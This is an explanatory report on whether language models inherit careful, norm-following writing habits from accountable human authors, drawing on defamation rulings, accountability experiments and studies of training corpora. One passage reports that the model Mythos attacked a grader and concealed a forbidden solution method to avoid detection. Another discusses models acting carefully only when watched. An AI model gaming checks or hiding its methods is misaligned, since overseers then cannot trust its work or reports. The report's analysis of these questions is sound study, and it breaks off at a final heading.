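# What language models inherit from text written by accountable people

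## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. Many of those people could face consequences for what they wrote. A reporter could lose her job over a false story, and a company could end up in court over a false claim in a prospectus. An author is accountable if others can identify them and penalise them for what they wrote. The penalty, called a sanction, may be lost trust, dismissal or damages. Accountability comes in degrees, and an organisation can be an accountable author just as a person can. A model that learns from accountable authors may pick up their careful habits even though it faces no comparable sanction, and people who write about these systems disagree about how valuable those habits are.

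### One accusation, two writers

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more requests, it produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, of embezzling its money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that Riehl confirmed this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

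If Riehl had published the accusation word for word under his own name, Walters could have sued him, and editors could have stopped hiring him. Riehl also sat on the foundation's board (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog), so he would have had to face Walters's colleagues. Because Walters is a public figure, American law would have required him to prove "actual malice", meaning that Riehl knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. Riehl's own doubts would probably have been strong evidence of that.

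ChatGPT had none of this to lose. Walters sued OpenAI, the company that makes it, and OpenAI would have paid if he had won. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

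Human writers and their publishers can face large damages for false statements. In August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom a New York Times article had falsely placed at a fatal shooting. It was the first defamation verdict against the paper in more than fifty years, according to *Lessons From Kai Spears v. The New York Times Co* (2026), on the legal site Mondaq. For most reporters, losing their job is the more immediate risk. The technology site Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter after retracting one of his stories because it contained quotes fabricated by an AI tool, as TheWrap reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

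### How a model learns from text

A language model begins as billions of random numbers. Its developers feed it a very large corpus of web pages, books, articles and computer code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training then slightly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

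A newspaper article might say "the treasurer allegedly took the money". If a model in training has processed "the treasurer" and gives "allegedly" a probability of 0.2, its penalty is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). At 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. The calculation doesn't take libel into account. The newspaper may have used "allegedly" only because of its lawyers, but training raises the word's probability only because it is on the page. If an anonymous rant had "stole" in the same place, training would raise the probability of "stole" just as readily.

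This stage, called pretraining, is the first and largest part of the process. A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. In later training, which is everything after pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The chatbots that the public uses have had later training too.

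### The four premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most of the text on which developers train language models comes from accountable authors.
2. Accountability shaped what those authors wrote. They checked, hedged, credited sources and left things out partly because of what a breach of the norms could cost them.
3. A model trained to predict that text reproduces the patterns in it, these included.
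4. The model itself faces no sanction for what it writes.

So the model has the pattern without the pressure that produced it.

The first premise comes from studies of training corpora, the second from research on how people write when others can hold them to account, the third from machine learning, and the fourth from law and the philosophy of language. In this report, "borrowed accountability" means the norm-following patterns that a model learns from accountable authors, though it faces no sanctions itself. The term is not established in any of these fields.

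The conclusion also leaves open how durable a pattern is once the pressure behind it is gone. The pattern might survive, as a retired accountant goes on keeping every receipt, or it might be superficial and fail the first time it is tested.

### The hopeful conclusion

*Alignment By Default?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, takes a hopeful view. It argues that a model cannot learn to predict human language without absorbing what the essay calls normative structure, the standards and conventions by which people judge what others say and do. For example, someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation, and someone who offers an excuse admits that there was a rule. To predict what people write after an accusation, a model has to represent, in some form, that accusations call for answers. The essay concludes that pretraining leaves behind a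 "normative prior", a rough sense of how people behave and what counts as a reasonable reply, and that later training selects within that prior instead of building values from nothing.

If so, making an AI system competent also partly achieves alignment, which means getting the system to behave as people intend. The essay accepts, as a point of logic, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. But it denies that the thesis is a good guide to systems that learned from human text.

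Some of the essay's evidence comes from a March 2026 study that compared base models with the same models after further training, using thousands of human decisions in strategic games. Base models were better at predicting human behaviour in games of several rounds, where people build trust and retaliate, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The further-trained models did better in one-shot games. This is decent evidence that pretraining preserves a wide range of the ways people deal with each other, but weak evidence of good conduct, since that range includes retaliation.

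The essay discusses Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic described in April 2026. According to Anthropic's safety documentation, Mythos attacked a grading program that had rejected its code, and in rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Cosmos Institute compares this to the shortcuts of a desperate professional and concludes that models inherit "all of us", including the worse parts.

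That is awkward for the accountability argument, because people hide shortcuts from a supervisor precisely when they are accountable to one. Pressure on authors leaves traces of care in their writing, but also of concealment and excuses, and a model that learns to predict the text can pick up either. Premise 2 is true of both, though only the traces of care are reassuring.

The essay's thesis is also broader than the accountability argument. It draws on human text in general, including Reddit complaints about taxes, and would still hold if most of the corpus came from people with nothing at stake. The accountability argument is easier to refute because it makes a narrower claim about where the norms came from.

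### The sceptical conclusion

The same copying raises a different worry for readers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, a paper for the language-technology conference EMNLP, Srivastava (2025) argues that people could trust text because it was tied to a "thinking, accountable mind", and that language models cut that tie. The paper draws on the speech-act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who held that saying something is often a way of doing something, such as promising or declaring. Such an act works because the speaker intends it and the listener recognises the intention. In one of Srivastava's examples, a judge reads a defendant's beautifully written letter of remorse. If a model generated the letter, the judge learns nothing from it about the defendant's remorse.

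Readers could once challenge or sue the author of a false text. With generated text, Srivastava argues, responsibility spreads over the person who typed the prompt, the developers who trained the model and whoever created the data. The paper proposes to measure part of the trouble as "authorship entropy":

H(A|T) = −Σ P(a|T) log P(a|T)

T is a text, and a runs over its possible authors: a human, any of several models, or unknown. A reader who is sure of the author has an entropy of zero, and one who gives even odds to a human and a single model has an entropy of one bit. But a reader who is certain that a particular chatbot wrote the text also has an entropy of zero, and that certainty doesn't help them find anyone who will answer for its errors. The formula measures uncertainty about who or what wrote a text, which is only loosely connected to whether anyone is accountable for it. Srivastava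 concedes that many of the paper's constructs remain speculative without empirical grounding.

The larger difficulty is that "thinking, accountable mind" combines two reasons to trust a text: a mind thought it through, and someone is answerable for it. Srivastava lists, among the opposing views, the point that technical manuals and corporate reports rarely reflect a single voice. No single mind produces an annual report, but shareholders can still sue over it. In 2026, a Munich court classed Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, as the company's own content and held Google directly liable for false claims in them, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The publishers wronged by the summaries could sue Google even though the text had no human author.

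The hopeful and sceptical conclusions are compatible, because Cosmos Institute's is about what a model tends to write and Srivastava's is about what a reader may infer from it. A model could write scrupulously nine times out of ten, and a reader still couldn't tell from its scrupulous tone which answer was the tenth.

### Knowledge, conduct and motive

Cosmos Institute raises an objection to its own view: playing saints and villains equally well does not make an actor a saint. It replies that a simulator of the whole range of human judgement has internalised the structure that makes later training work. That may well be true, but it only explains why developers find it easy to steer a model towards decent conduct. It does not answer the objection that the model might not be bound by anything.

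It helps to separate what a model might inherit. Consider the norm that a writer checks a criminal accusation before passing it on.

- **Knowledge** of the norm: the model can state it, and can pick out which of two drafts breaks it.
- **Conduct** that fits the norm: the model declines to make the accusation, or reports that it could not read the document.
- A **motive** to keep the norm: something in the model holds its conduct in place when the context pulls the other way, for instance when a user keeps asking for a summary that the model cannot honestly supply. The word implies no feelings, only a cause that works across situations.

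Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT illustrates how a model can produce cautious phrases without reliably following the norm behind them. ChatGPT first replied that the link would not open, which fitted the norm. A few requests later, it produced the accusation. An expert for OpenAI testified that even this output contained warnings and contradictions that marked it as unreliable. This is one exchange with a 2023 system, and the testimony came from the defendant's side, so the example proves little about current models.

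Training a model to predict careful writing gives no obvious reason to expect it to acquire a motive for care. One reporter might check every accusation because she thinks it wrong not to, and another because the legal department insists. Their articles may be identical. If the legal department were removed, only the first would go on checking, but this difference would not be visible in articles written while the department was there. A model trained on those articles could learn to be careful always or only when someone seems to be watching, and both would fit the training text equally well.

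### What would count as evidence

Researchers can check Premise 1 by sorting a corpus by source and estimating how much comes from newspapers, journals, courts and companies, and how much from anonymous forums. The word "most" matters less than it seems to, because a model that learns to tell kinds of author apart could learn how careful authors write from a minority of careful text. Even a large majority might not be enough if the model blends all the authors together.

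The useful evidence for premise 2 compares writing with and without the pressure. Such evidence could compare what the same people write under their own names and under pseudonyms, or what people in the same trade write before and after a change in the law. Comparing newspapers with forums is not enough, because careful people may choose careers that reward care.

An experiment on premise 3 would train models that differ only in whose text they learned from, and look for differences in conduct as well as knowledge. Cosmos Institute offers two observations that would count against its own version of the premise. The first is that base models' tendency towards human behaviour stays the same however the prompt is framed. The second is that developers could align a system with no human content in its training as readily as they align a language model. The first test is too easy, because a pure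 mimic with no commitment to anything would pass it. The second is a real test but hard to run, because the system would have to do without human language, demonstrations and reward signals.

Courts have complicated Premise 4, which looks obvious. In September 2026 the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of an answer that AI Mode, its generative search feature, gave about a local doctor. The answer said he had a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, as Pfitzer (2026) recounts in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"). All of these belonged to another former professor. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation and can still challenge the order, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026), which also describes a Berlin ruling from June that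 treated AI Overviews as a kind of search result and not as Google's own speech. The question is also unsettled in American law. In July 2026 Google failed to get a court to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

In all of these cases the defendant is a company. The MIT professor Deb Roy writes in an essay for The Atlantic, excerpted by MIT News, that sanctions presuppose a continuous agent whose future can get worse because of what it said. Google is such an agent and has every reason to make its product more careful. Whether anything Google then does to the model also counts as a sanction on the model depends on what later training does to the habits it learned in pretraining.

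## How accountability changes what people write

Few people would deny premise 2, that accountability shapes what people write. It is less clear that it pushes them to tell the truth, since writers can stay out of trouble in other ways.

### What happens to a risky sentence

Suppose two former employees tell a reporter that a charity's treasurer stole money, and she types "The treasurer stole $40,000." She expects the treasurer, his lawyer and her editor to judge that sentence, so she considers the consequences she could face for publishing it. She could delete it, ask for the bank records to check it, or soften it to "questions remain about $40,000". She could also attribute it to the two employees, which tells readers where the claim came from and may shift some of the blame.

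Other people check a draft before it is published. At a newspaper, an editor asks the reporter how she knows what she wrote, and a lawyer may strike out a figure. Reviewers do similar work at a scientific journal, and forum moderators delete posts that have already appeared. All of them have their own worries, so they may remove things that the author was willing to publish. A language model trained on the published newspaper story gets the softened sentence but not the original.

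A simple rule captures the author's side of this. She writes the claim if

g > q × L

Here g is what she gains by writing the claim, q is the chance of exposure (someone who can penalise her notices the claim and objects), and L is what she then loses. If g is 10, q is 0.2 and L is 100, her expected loss is 20, which is more than she gains, so she leaves the claim out. Someone posting the same claim under a throwaway name might lose only the account. If L is then 5, with g and q unchanged, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain, so that person posts the claim.

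She can also change the numbers by checking the claim or softening it. If the bank records support the claim, checking them lowers q. Softening usually lowers both g and L, because a vague accusation is less interesting and less risky. If "questions remain" is worth 6 to her and she could lose 20 by printing it, her expected loss is 4, so she publishes it. The rule also explains why editors cut claims that reporters would print. A reporter who could lose only 40 would publish, since her expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Her newspaper could lose 500 in court, an expected loss of 100, so it would cut the claim even if the story were worth several times more to the paper than to her.

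Nobody does these calculations while writing, and some writers would check the records even if L were zero. The rule also depends on what writers believe about q and L, and they may be badly wrong about both.

### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested premise 2 on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election. They sent a third of the legislators three letters about PolitiFact, which rates politicians' claims on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The letters said that PolitiFact was active in the legislator's state, described what a bad rating could do to a career, and reproduced two "Pants on Fire" verdicts from elsewhere. Another third got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest got no letters.

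Between the first mailing and election day, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 22 legislators in the two comparison groups (2.8%) and 5 in the warned group (1.3%). The experiment was well designed, but its result is only suggestive. The warned group's rate was less than half that of the comparison groups, but the difference amounts to about six people, since about 11 warned legislators would have been questioned at the comparison groups' rate. Nyhan and Reifler report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just over the usual cutoff of 0.05.

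It also gives a rough idea of q in real life. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during those weeks, about 2%. At that rate, a claim worth 10 would be worth making unless the penalty for a bad rating exceeded about 450. Either legislators dread a bad rating, or the letters made a rare event feel likely. The letters may also have reminded legislators that lying is wrong, and Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from fear of a bad rating.

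The warned legislators appeared in about as many news articles as the others, and their websites were about as long. Nyhan and Reifler conclude that the letters changed what legislators said without reducing how much they said. But one of the paper's reviewers suggested that the legislators might have kept talking while making fewer specific claims, a possibility the experiment did not test.

In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their public statements carried by the main news agencies. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one MP who had made a false statement the week before, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the MP on Twitter.

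The ten fact-checked MPs had been making an average of 0.67 false statements a week. After the fact-check, that average fell by about 0.38 relative to the other MPs, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because people picked after a bad week tend to do better the next week. MPs who were eligible that week but were not drawn also improved, though on average less than half as much. The sample was small, but the researchers got similar results after adding a pilot study and an observational sample, which brought the total to 20 fact-checked politicians out of 86.

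The fact-checked MPs did not make more correct statements. They said somewhat less overall, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify. Of the reporter's options, they chose deleting and softening, and there is little sign that they checked more. That makes sense under the rule, because nobody can expose a claim that is too vague to be false. A language model trained on what these MPs said afterwards would learn from fewer false statements, but also from vaguer ones.

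The Italian study also complicates the American one. Mattozzi and colleagues quote a line from the American letters warning that lying politicians put their careers at risk, "but only when those lies are exposed". That reminder seemed to be enough in the United States. In Italy, MPs seem to have cut back on false statements only when they were fact-checked themselves. Their party colleagues did not cut back, even though the researchers advertised the fact-checks around parliament.

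MPs became more careful after being caught even though another fact-check soon was unlikely, since Pagella Politica seldom returns quickly to the same mid-ranking politician. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that L rises, because a second public embarrassment does more damage than the first. They point out that MPs who had already received a bad verdict in the previous year reacted more strongly, but only two of the ten fact-checked MPs had, so this evidence is thin.

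There is better evidence that the reputational loss, L, exists. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of claims about abortion in which fact-checks lowered people's opinion of the political figures who had spread false claims. Fact-checks can also reduce the gain, g, because a false claim is worth less to the politician who made it if fewer people share it. Beeder and Sørensen (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced a French finding that fact-checking made people about 45% less likely to share false statements from right-wing populist parties.

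### Known and unknown audiences

Experiments on politicians measure what they say. To study the thinking that comes first, psychologists have asked people who expect to defend their views to write down their thoughts. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four controversial issues, including the death penalty and affirmative action. They promised some participants complete anonymity and told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of those expecting a conversation, some knew nothing about the other person's views, some expected a liberal and some expected a conservative. Half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half did so afterwards.

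The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how far a person recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. Someone who wrote that capital punishment was simply barbaric got a 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved it, but worried about executing an innocent person, got a 3. The last column of the table gives the opinions of those who wrote their thoughts first, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means more liberal.

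| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written before giving an opinion | Complexity, thoughts written after | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who did not know their audience's views, and had not yet taken a stand, wrote the most complex thoughts. They seem to have been anticipating objections from any side. People who knew the audience's views moved their own opinions towards them and did little extra thinking. Once people had committed themselves to a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, and they spent the time collecting reasons why they had been right.

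All participants had been told that their written thoughts were confidential and untraceable. The pressure of the coming conversation still affected those notes, which suggests that it changed how people thought as well as what they were willing to say in public. This supports premise 2, because if accountability affected only the final wording, a text would carry much less of the reasoning behind it.

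The scoring measures how complex the notes are and ignores whether they are true. A person can weigh five considerations and still get the answer wrong. As evidence about accuracy, Tetlock and colleagues cite Tetlock's earlier experiments, in which people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave and less attached to their first impressions.

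By the end of the 1990s there were enough of these experiments to fill a long review. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. In a follow-up review, Lerner (2003) rejected two simple answers about when accountability helps and proposed a framework with several factors.

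In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that accountability helps when people respect the audience, don't know what it thinks and have no earlier position to defend. Most forms of accountability don't meet those conditions. A columnist usually knows what her readers think. A company answering a complaint has a past decision to defend, and so does a scientist replying to a critic. By Tetlock's reasoning, these people are more likely to flatter their audience or defend their position than to reconsider it.

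In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving them links to fact-checking websites. Afterwards, these users shared lower-quality news and more partisan content. Like the Italian MPs, they had already taken a public stand when they were corrected. But the fact-check could hurt the MPs' careers, and they cut back on false claims, while a stranger who could do nothing to them had corrected the Twitter users. The size of L may explain the difference, but this is a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

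### Truth is not in the formula

Under the rule, the reporter with g at 10, q at 0.2 and L at 100 drops the accusation whether or not the treasurer stole the money. If he did steal it, and he is rich and likes to sue, she cuts a true sentence for the same reason she would cut a false one. Whether the accusation is true affects her decision only by changing q, and how much it changes q depends on who is judging.

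For example, an employee writing a brochure for a new phone knows that the battery drains quickly in cold weather. Mentioning this might be worth 1 to her conscience, but her manager would almost certainly notice (q is 0.9), and she might lose 50 in standing. So she leaves it out and writes that this is the company's best battery yet, which nobody with power over her will object to. She is an accountable author in every sense used here, and accountability has made her text less informative.

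*Do the Right Thing* reports a similar result from an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The article notes that this differs considerably from earlier laboratory findings. Hall (2015), reviewing later research, lists flawed performance evaluations among the known drawbacks of accountability, which seems plausible when a manager has to deliver the evaluation in person.

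State legislators provide the starkest contrast, because they were also the subjects of Nyhan and Reifler's experiment. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Big Lie among state legislators*, Republican state legislators made or endorsed claims of election fraud more than 2,000 times on Twitter between December 2020 and February 2023. Voters could identify them and vote them out, and fact-checkers could look up the claims. But being identifiable helps only if someone who matters to the author objects to the falsehood. If a legislator's party and voters reward such a claim, g is large and a fact-checker can add little to L.

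Some audiences do care about accuracy, and journalists may be such an audience for one another. In *Why do journalists fact-check?*, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016) report a 2014 field experiment on what would get political reporters to fact-check more. Messages about the high status of fact-checking and its place in journalistic values increased it, while messages about reader demand worked somewhat less well. So part of the pressure on reporters may come from wanting the respect of other reporters, who think less of a colleague for getting things wrong. This is close to the best case for premise 2, because the author respects the audience and the audience cares about accuracy.

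The experiments support premise 2. Accountability changes what people say and write, and sometimes makes them more accurate. But the pattern it leaves in a text is that people say what their audience would not punish, and honesty is only one way to do that. The Italian MPs did it by being vague, and people in Tetlock's experiment did it by agreeing with the listener.

This makes the hopeful conclusion harder to support. A company may write a frank list of risks for its regulator and a glowing brochure for its customers in the same week, and it is accountable for both. Counting both simply as text by an accountable author would hide the difference in frankness, which matters most for what a language model could learn from them.

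## How much training text comes from accountable authors

A model trained on web pages learns from both the company's frank list of risks and its glowing brochure, so the amount of each matters. Premise 1 is that most training text comes from accountable authors. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, since web pages rarely state who could be sued or sacked over them. But researchers have counted who runs websites and what kinds of pages the web contains, which allows a rough test.

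### Who runs the websites

Much of the text in modern training sets comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of public web pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language websites with a page describing whoever runs them. It found 10.3 million, and classified 7.7 million as belonging to organisations and 2.6 million as belonging to individuals. It counted a site as an organisation's if the page's web address contained "about-us", and as an individual's if it contained "about-me" or "bio". Where the address said only "about", a classifier decided from clues such as pronouns and people's names.

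This appears to support premise 1. Organisations run three-quarters of these sites, and an organisation usually has a name, an address and something to lose. Most of the individuals are also fairly open about who they are, since 78% mention an occupation or another role, such as "designer" or "pastor".

But the study leaves out every site without an "about" page, and people who want to stay anonymous have a reason not to write one. The study also counts each site once, so a national newspaper's site has the same weight as a dog walker's. The owner of a site may not have written everything on it either. For example, a newspaper's website can include thousands of comments from readers.

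### What kinds of pages there are

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted text instead of websites. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and removed duplicates and obvious junk, which left 200 billion. They sorted the remaining text into 24 formats, such as news articles and comment sections. Large language models labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model was trained to reproduce the labels. Its labels matched those of the best large model about 92% of the time on pages that the large model had labelled with high confidence.

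The format of a page is only a hint about what its author could lose. The table grades each format by whether the author has a name, whether that identity lasts, and whether anyone can penalize the author. The percentages come from Wettig and colleagues, but the grades are this report's own rough judgements, and a reader could fairly dispute several of them.

| Format | Share of text (%) | Named author | Lasting identity | Who can impose a cost | Grade |
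|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 9.0 | Usually | Yes | Editors, courts | Strong |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | Yes | Yes | Reviewers, employers | Strong |
| Product page | 11.5 | Company | Yes | Customers, regulators | Strong |
| Organisation's news or "about" page | 5.1 | Organisation | Yes | Customers, members | Strong |
| Customer support, documentation, legal notice, FAQ | 2.4 | Organisation | Yes | Customers, courts | Strong |
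| Personal blog | 22.9 | Sometimes | Often | Readers, sometimes an employer | Uncertain |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | Often | Varies | Varies | Uncertain |
| Knowledge article, tutorial | 7.2 | Varies | Varies | Readers, other editors | Uncertain |
| Listicle, audio transcript, creative writing, personal "about" page | 8.6 | Varies | Varies | Varies | Uncertain |
| Comment section | 8.3 | Rarely | Username | Moderators | Weak |
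| User review, Q&A forum | 2.7 | Rarely | Username | Moderators | Weak |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | Rarely | No | Hardly anyone | Weak |
| Content listing, structured data, truncated page | 10.9 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |

Formats with a strong grade make up 30.7% of the text, formats with a weak grade 13.2%, and uncertain formats 45.3%. Premise 1 therefore depends on the uncertain formats. Accountable authors would need to have written about 43% of the uncertain text for the total to pass one half. Adding only the personal blogs to the strong formats gives 53.6%, and adding all the uncertain formats except the blogs gives 53.1%.

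Bloggers vary widely in how much they have to lose. A dentist who blogs under her own name could lose patients over a false claim about a rival practice, while someone who reviews films under a made-up name could lose the reputation attached to that name. Most of the text plausibly comes from people with at least something at stake, but these figures don't establish that.

The strong grade is also weak evidence of honesty. More than half of the strongly graded text consists of product pages and of organisations' news and "about" pages, which exist largely to make the organisation look good. News articles and academic writing, whose readers are most likely to punish a false statement, make up 11.7% of all the text. That figure is more relevant than 30.7% to whether models will inherit honesty.

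Most Wikipedia editors write under usernames and have little to lose, but their articles are full of citations and cautious wording. Other editors can delete unsourced claims within minutes, and administrators can block people who keep adding them. These sanctions are small but very likely, so in the earlier rule L is tiny and q is high. Authors with little to lose may still write carefully if someone checks their work.

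### Banned forums and unreliable news

Some of the text comes from places where readers reward people for breaking norms. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the corpus that OpenAI used to train its early language model GPT-2, along with a public imitation called OpenWebText. Each contains about 8 million documents. An automated tool that scores text for rudeness and disrespect rated 4.3% of the documents in OpenAI's corpus and 2.1% of those in OpenWebText as toxic. OpenAI's corpus had the higher rate even though the company had blocked a list of offensive forums. The scores are rough, because such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

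Gehman and colleagues also found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links shared on Reddit forums that Reddit has since banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 shared on WhiteRights, a banned forum. These documents are the linked pages, not the forum posts, so some may be ordinary news stories that forum members wanted to complain about.

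They also found that, among documents that appear in both corpora and come from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites with low or mixed reliability. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks, because an unreliable news site may have a named owner who answers to a loyal audience that likes the site as it is, much like the state legislators who repeated false claims of election fraud.

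All of this shows that unpleasant and unreliable text gets into training sets. Measuring how much it changes a model's behavior requires experiments.

### Filters choose again

Developers usually score the pages Common Crawl collects and train only on those that seem best. Their criteria have changed several times. GPT-2's corpus included only pages linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, a measure of how many users liked the post. Even a newspaper story that editors and lawyers may have shaped reached GPT-2 only if a few Reddit users, most of them pseudonymous, approved of the link.

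For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia articles, Reddit-linked pages and books from ordinary web pages, and favoured web pages that resembled the first group. Meta's first LLaMA model used a similar method, with pages cited by Wikipedia as the examples of good text. That filter may come closer than most to selecting accountable authors, because Wikipedia's editors often cite newspapers and journals. But it scores pages only on their wording and doesn't check who wrote them.

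Lucy and colleagues tested whose pages such filters remove. One set of filters, which DeepMind had used for its model Gopher, consisted of 19 simple rules about things like length, repetition and symbols. The rules removed 40% of the pages from online stores, 19% of those from legal websites and 16% of those by people who call themselves hypnotherapists. They probably removed more store pages because shops list products, while lawyers and hypnotherapists write in full paragraphs. That lawyers have to choose their words carefully is a less likely explanation, since the rules removed a smaller share of hypnotherapists' pages than of legal ones.

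Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of two newer filters. FineWeb-Edu uses a small model that imitates Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter picked the roughly 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from the same 200 billion. The table combines the team's figures with the grades above.

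| Share of text (%) | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All formats graded strong | 30.7 | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| All formats graded uncertain | 45.3 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| All formats graded weak | 13.2 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
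| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Legal notice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

FineWeb-Edu slightly reduces the strongly graded share, mainly by removing product pages. But it raises the combined share of news articles and academic writing from 11.7% to 16.4%, so it probably supports the hopeful conclusion. It also more than quadruples the share of knowledge articles.

DCLM halves the strongly graded share and keeps more comment sections and personal blogs. This makes some sense, because a chatbot conversation probably reads more like a forum answer than a court report. Both filters keep few legal notices, which may be the most carefully vetted writing on the web.

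After filtering with DCLM, accountable authors would need to have written about 55% of the uncertain text for premise 1 to hold, compared with 43% before filtering and 39% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu. So premise 1 could be true of one model and false of another because their developers chose different filters. Lucy and colleagues note that developers sometimes describe their filtering too vaguely to reproduce, and for those models outsiders can't check premise 1.

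### Who writes about wrongdoing

A treasurer who steals $40,000 from a charity seldom writes about it. If he gets caught, a reporter covers the arrest, prosecutors file charges and a judge explains the sentence. They are all accountable for what they write, and they all treat the theft as wrong. If nobody catches him, the only record may be a few false entries in the charity's books, which web crawlers won't copy.

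People who disapprove of wrongdoing probably wrote much of the training text about it. This inference is based on how such texts are produced, and there is little data to test it. The closest figure in Wettig and colleagues' study is that pages about crime and law make up 3.1% of the text, but that category doesn't separate court reports from criminals' boasts.

If the argument is right, it partly supports the hopeful conclusion, since a model would learn about theft together with the reasons people condemn it. But the model would also get a distorted idea of how often thieves get caught. In news reports, q is close to 1, because reporters usually hear of a theft only after someone has discovered it. In reality, q may be far lower. If a model learned good conduct as a response to near-certain exposure, what it learned might not apply when exposure is unlikely.

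Fiction is one exception, since novelists often describe undiscovered crimes. Lying is a more important one. A false claim on a product page is itself wrongdoing, and it enters the corpus with no narrator to label it false. The same is true of spam and unreliable news stories. The model is therefore trained on many examples of people breaking the norm of accuracy, the one that matters most here, with no sign that anything is wrong.

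Training text can also leave out good conduct. If the reporter phones the bank about the treasurer's accounts and then drops the story, no training set will include the call. If she publishes, the article may mention the bank records but not the two days she spent getting them.

The crawl also misses much of what people write. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, used only publicly accessible pages in its study of Common Crawl, and sites with paywalls or logins are likely underrepresented, according to its methodology. Some of the missing text has very accountable authors, such as newspapers that charge readers. But the crawl also lacks private messages, where people worry least about outsiders reading what they write. It is hard to say which loss is larger, but the public web consists mostly of text that people expected strangers to read.

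### Pages that models wrote

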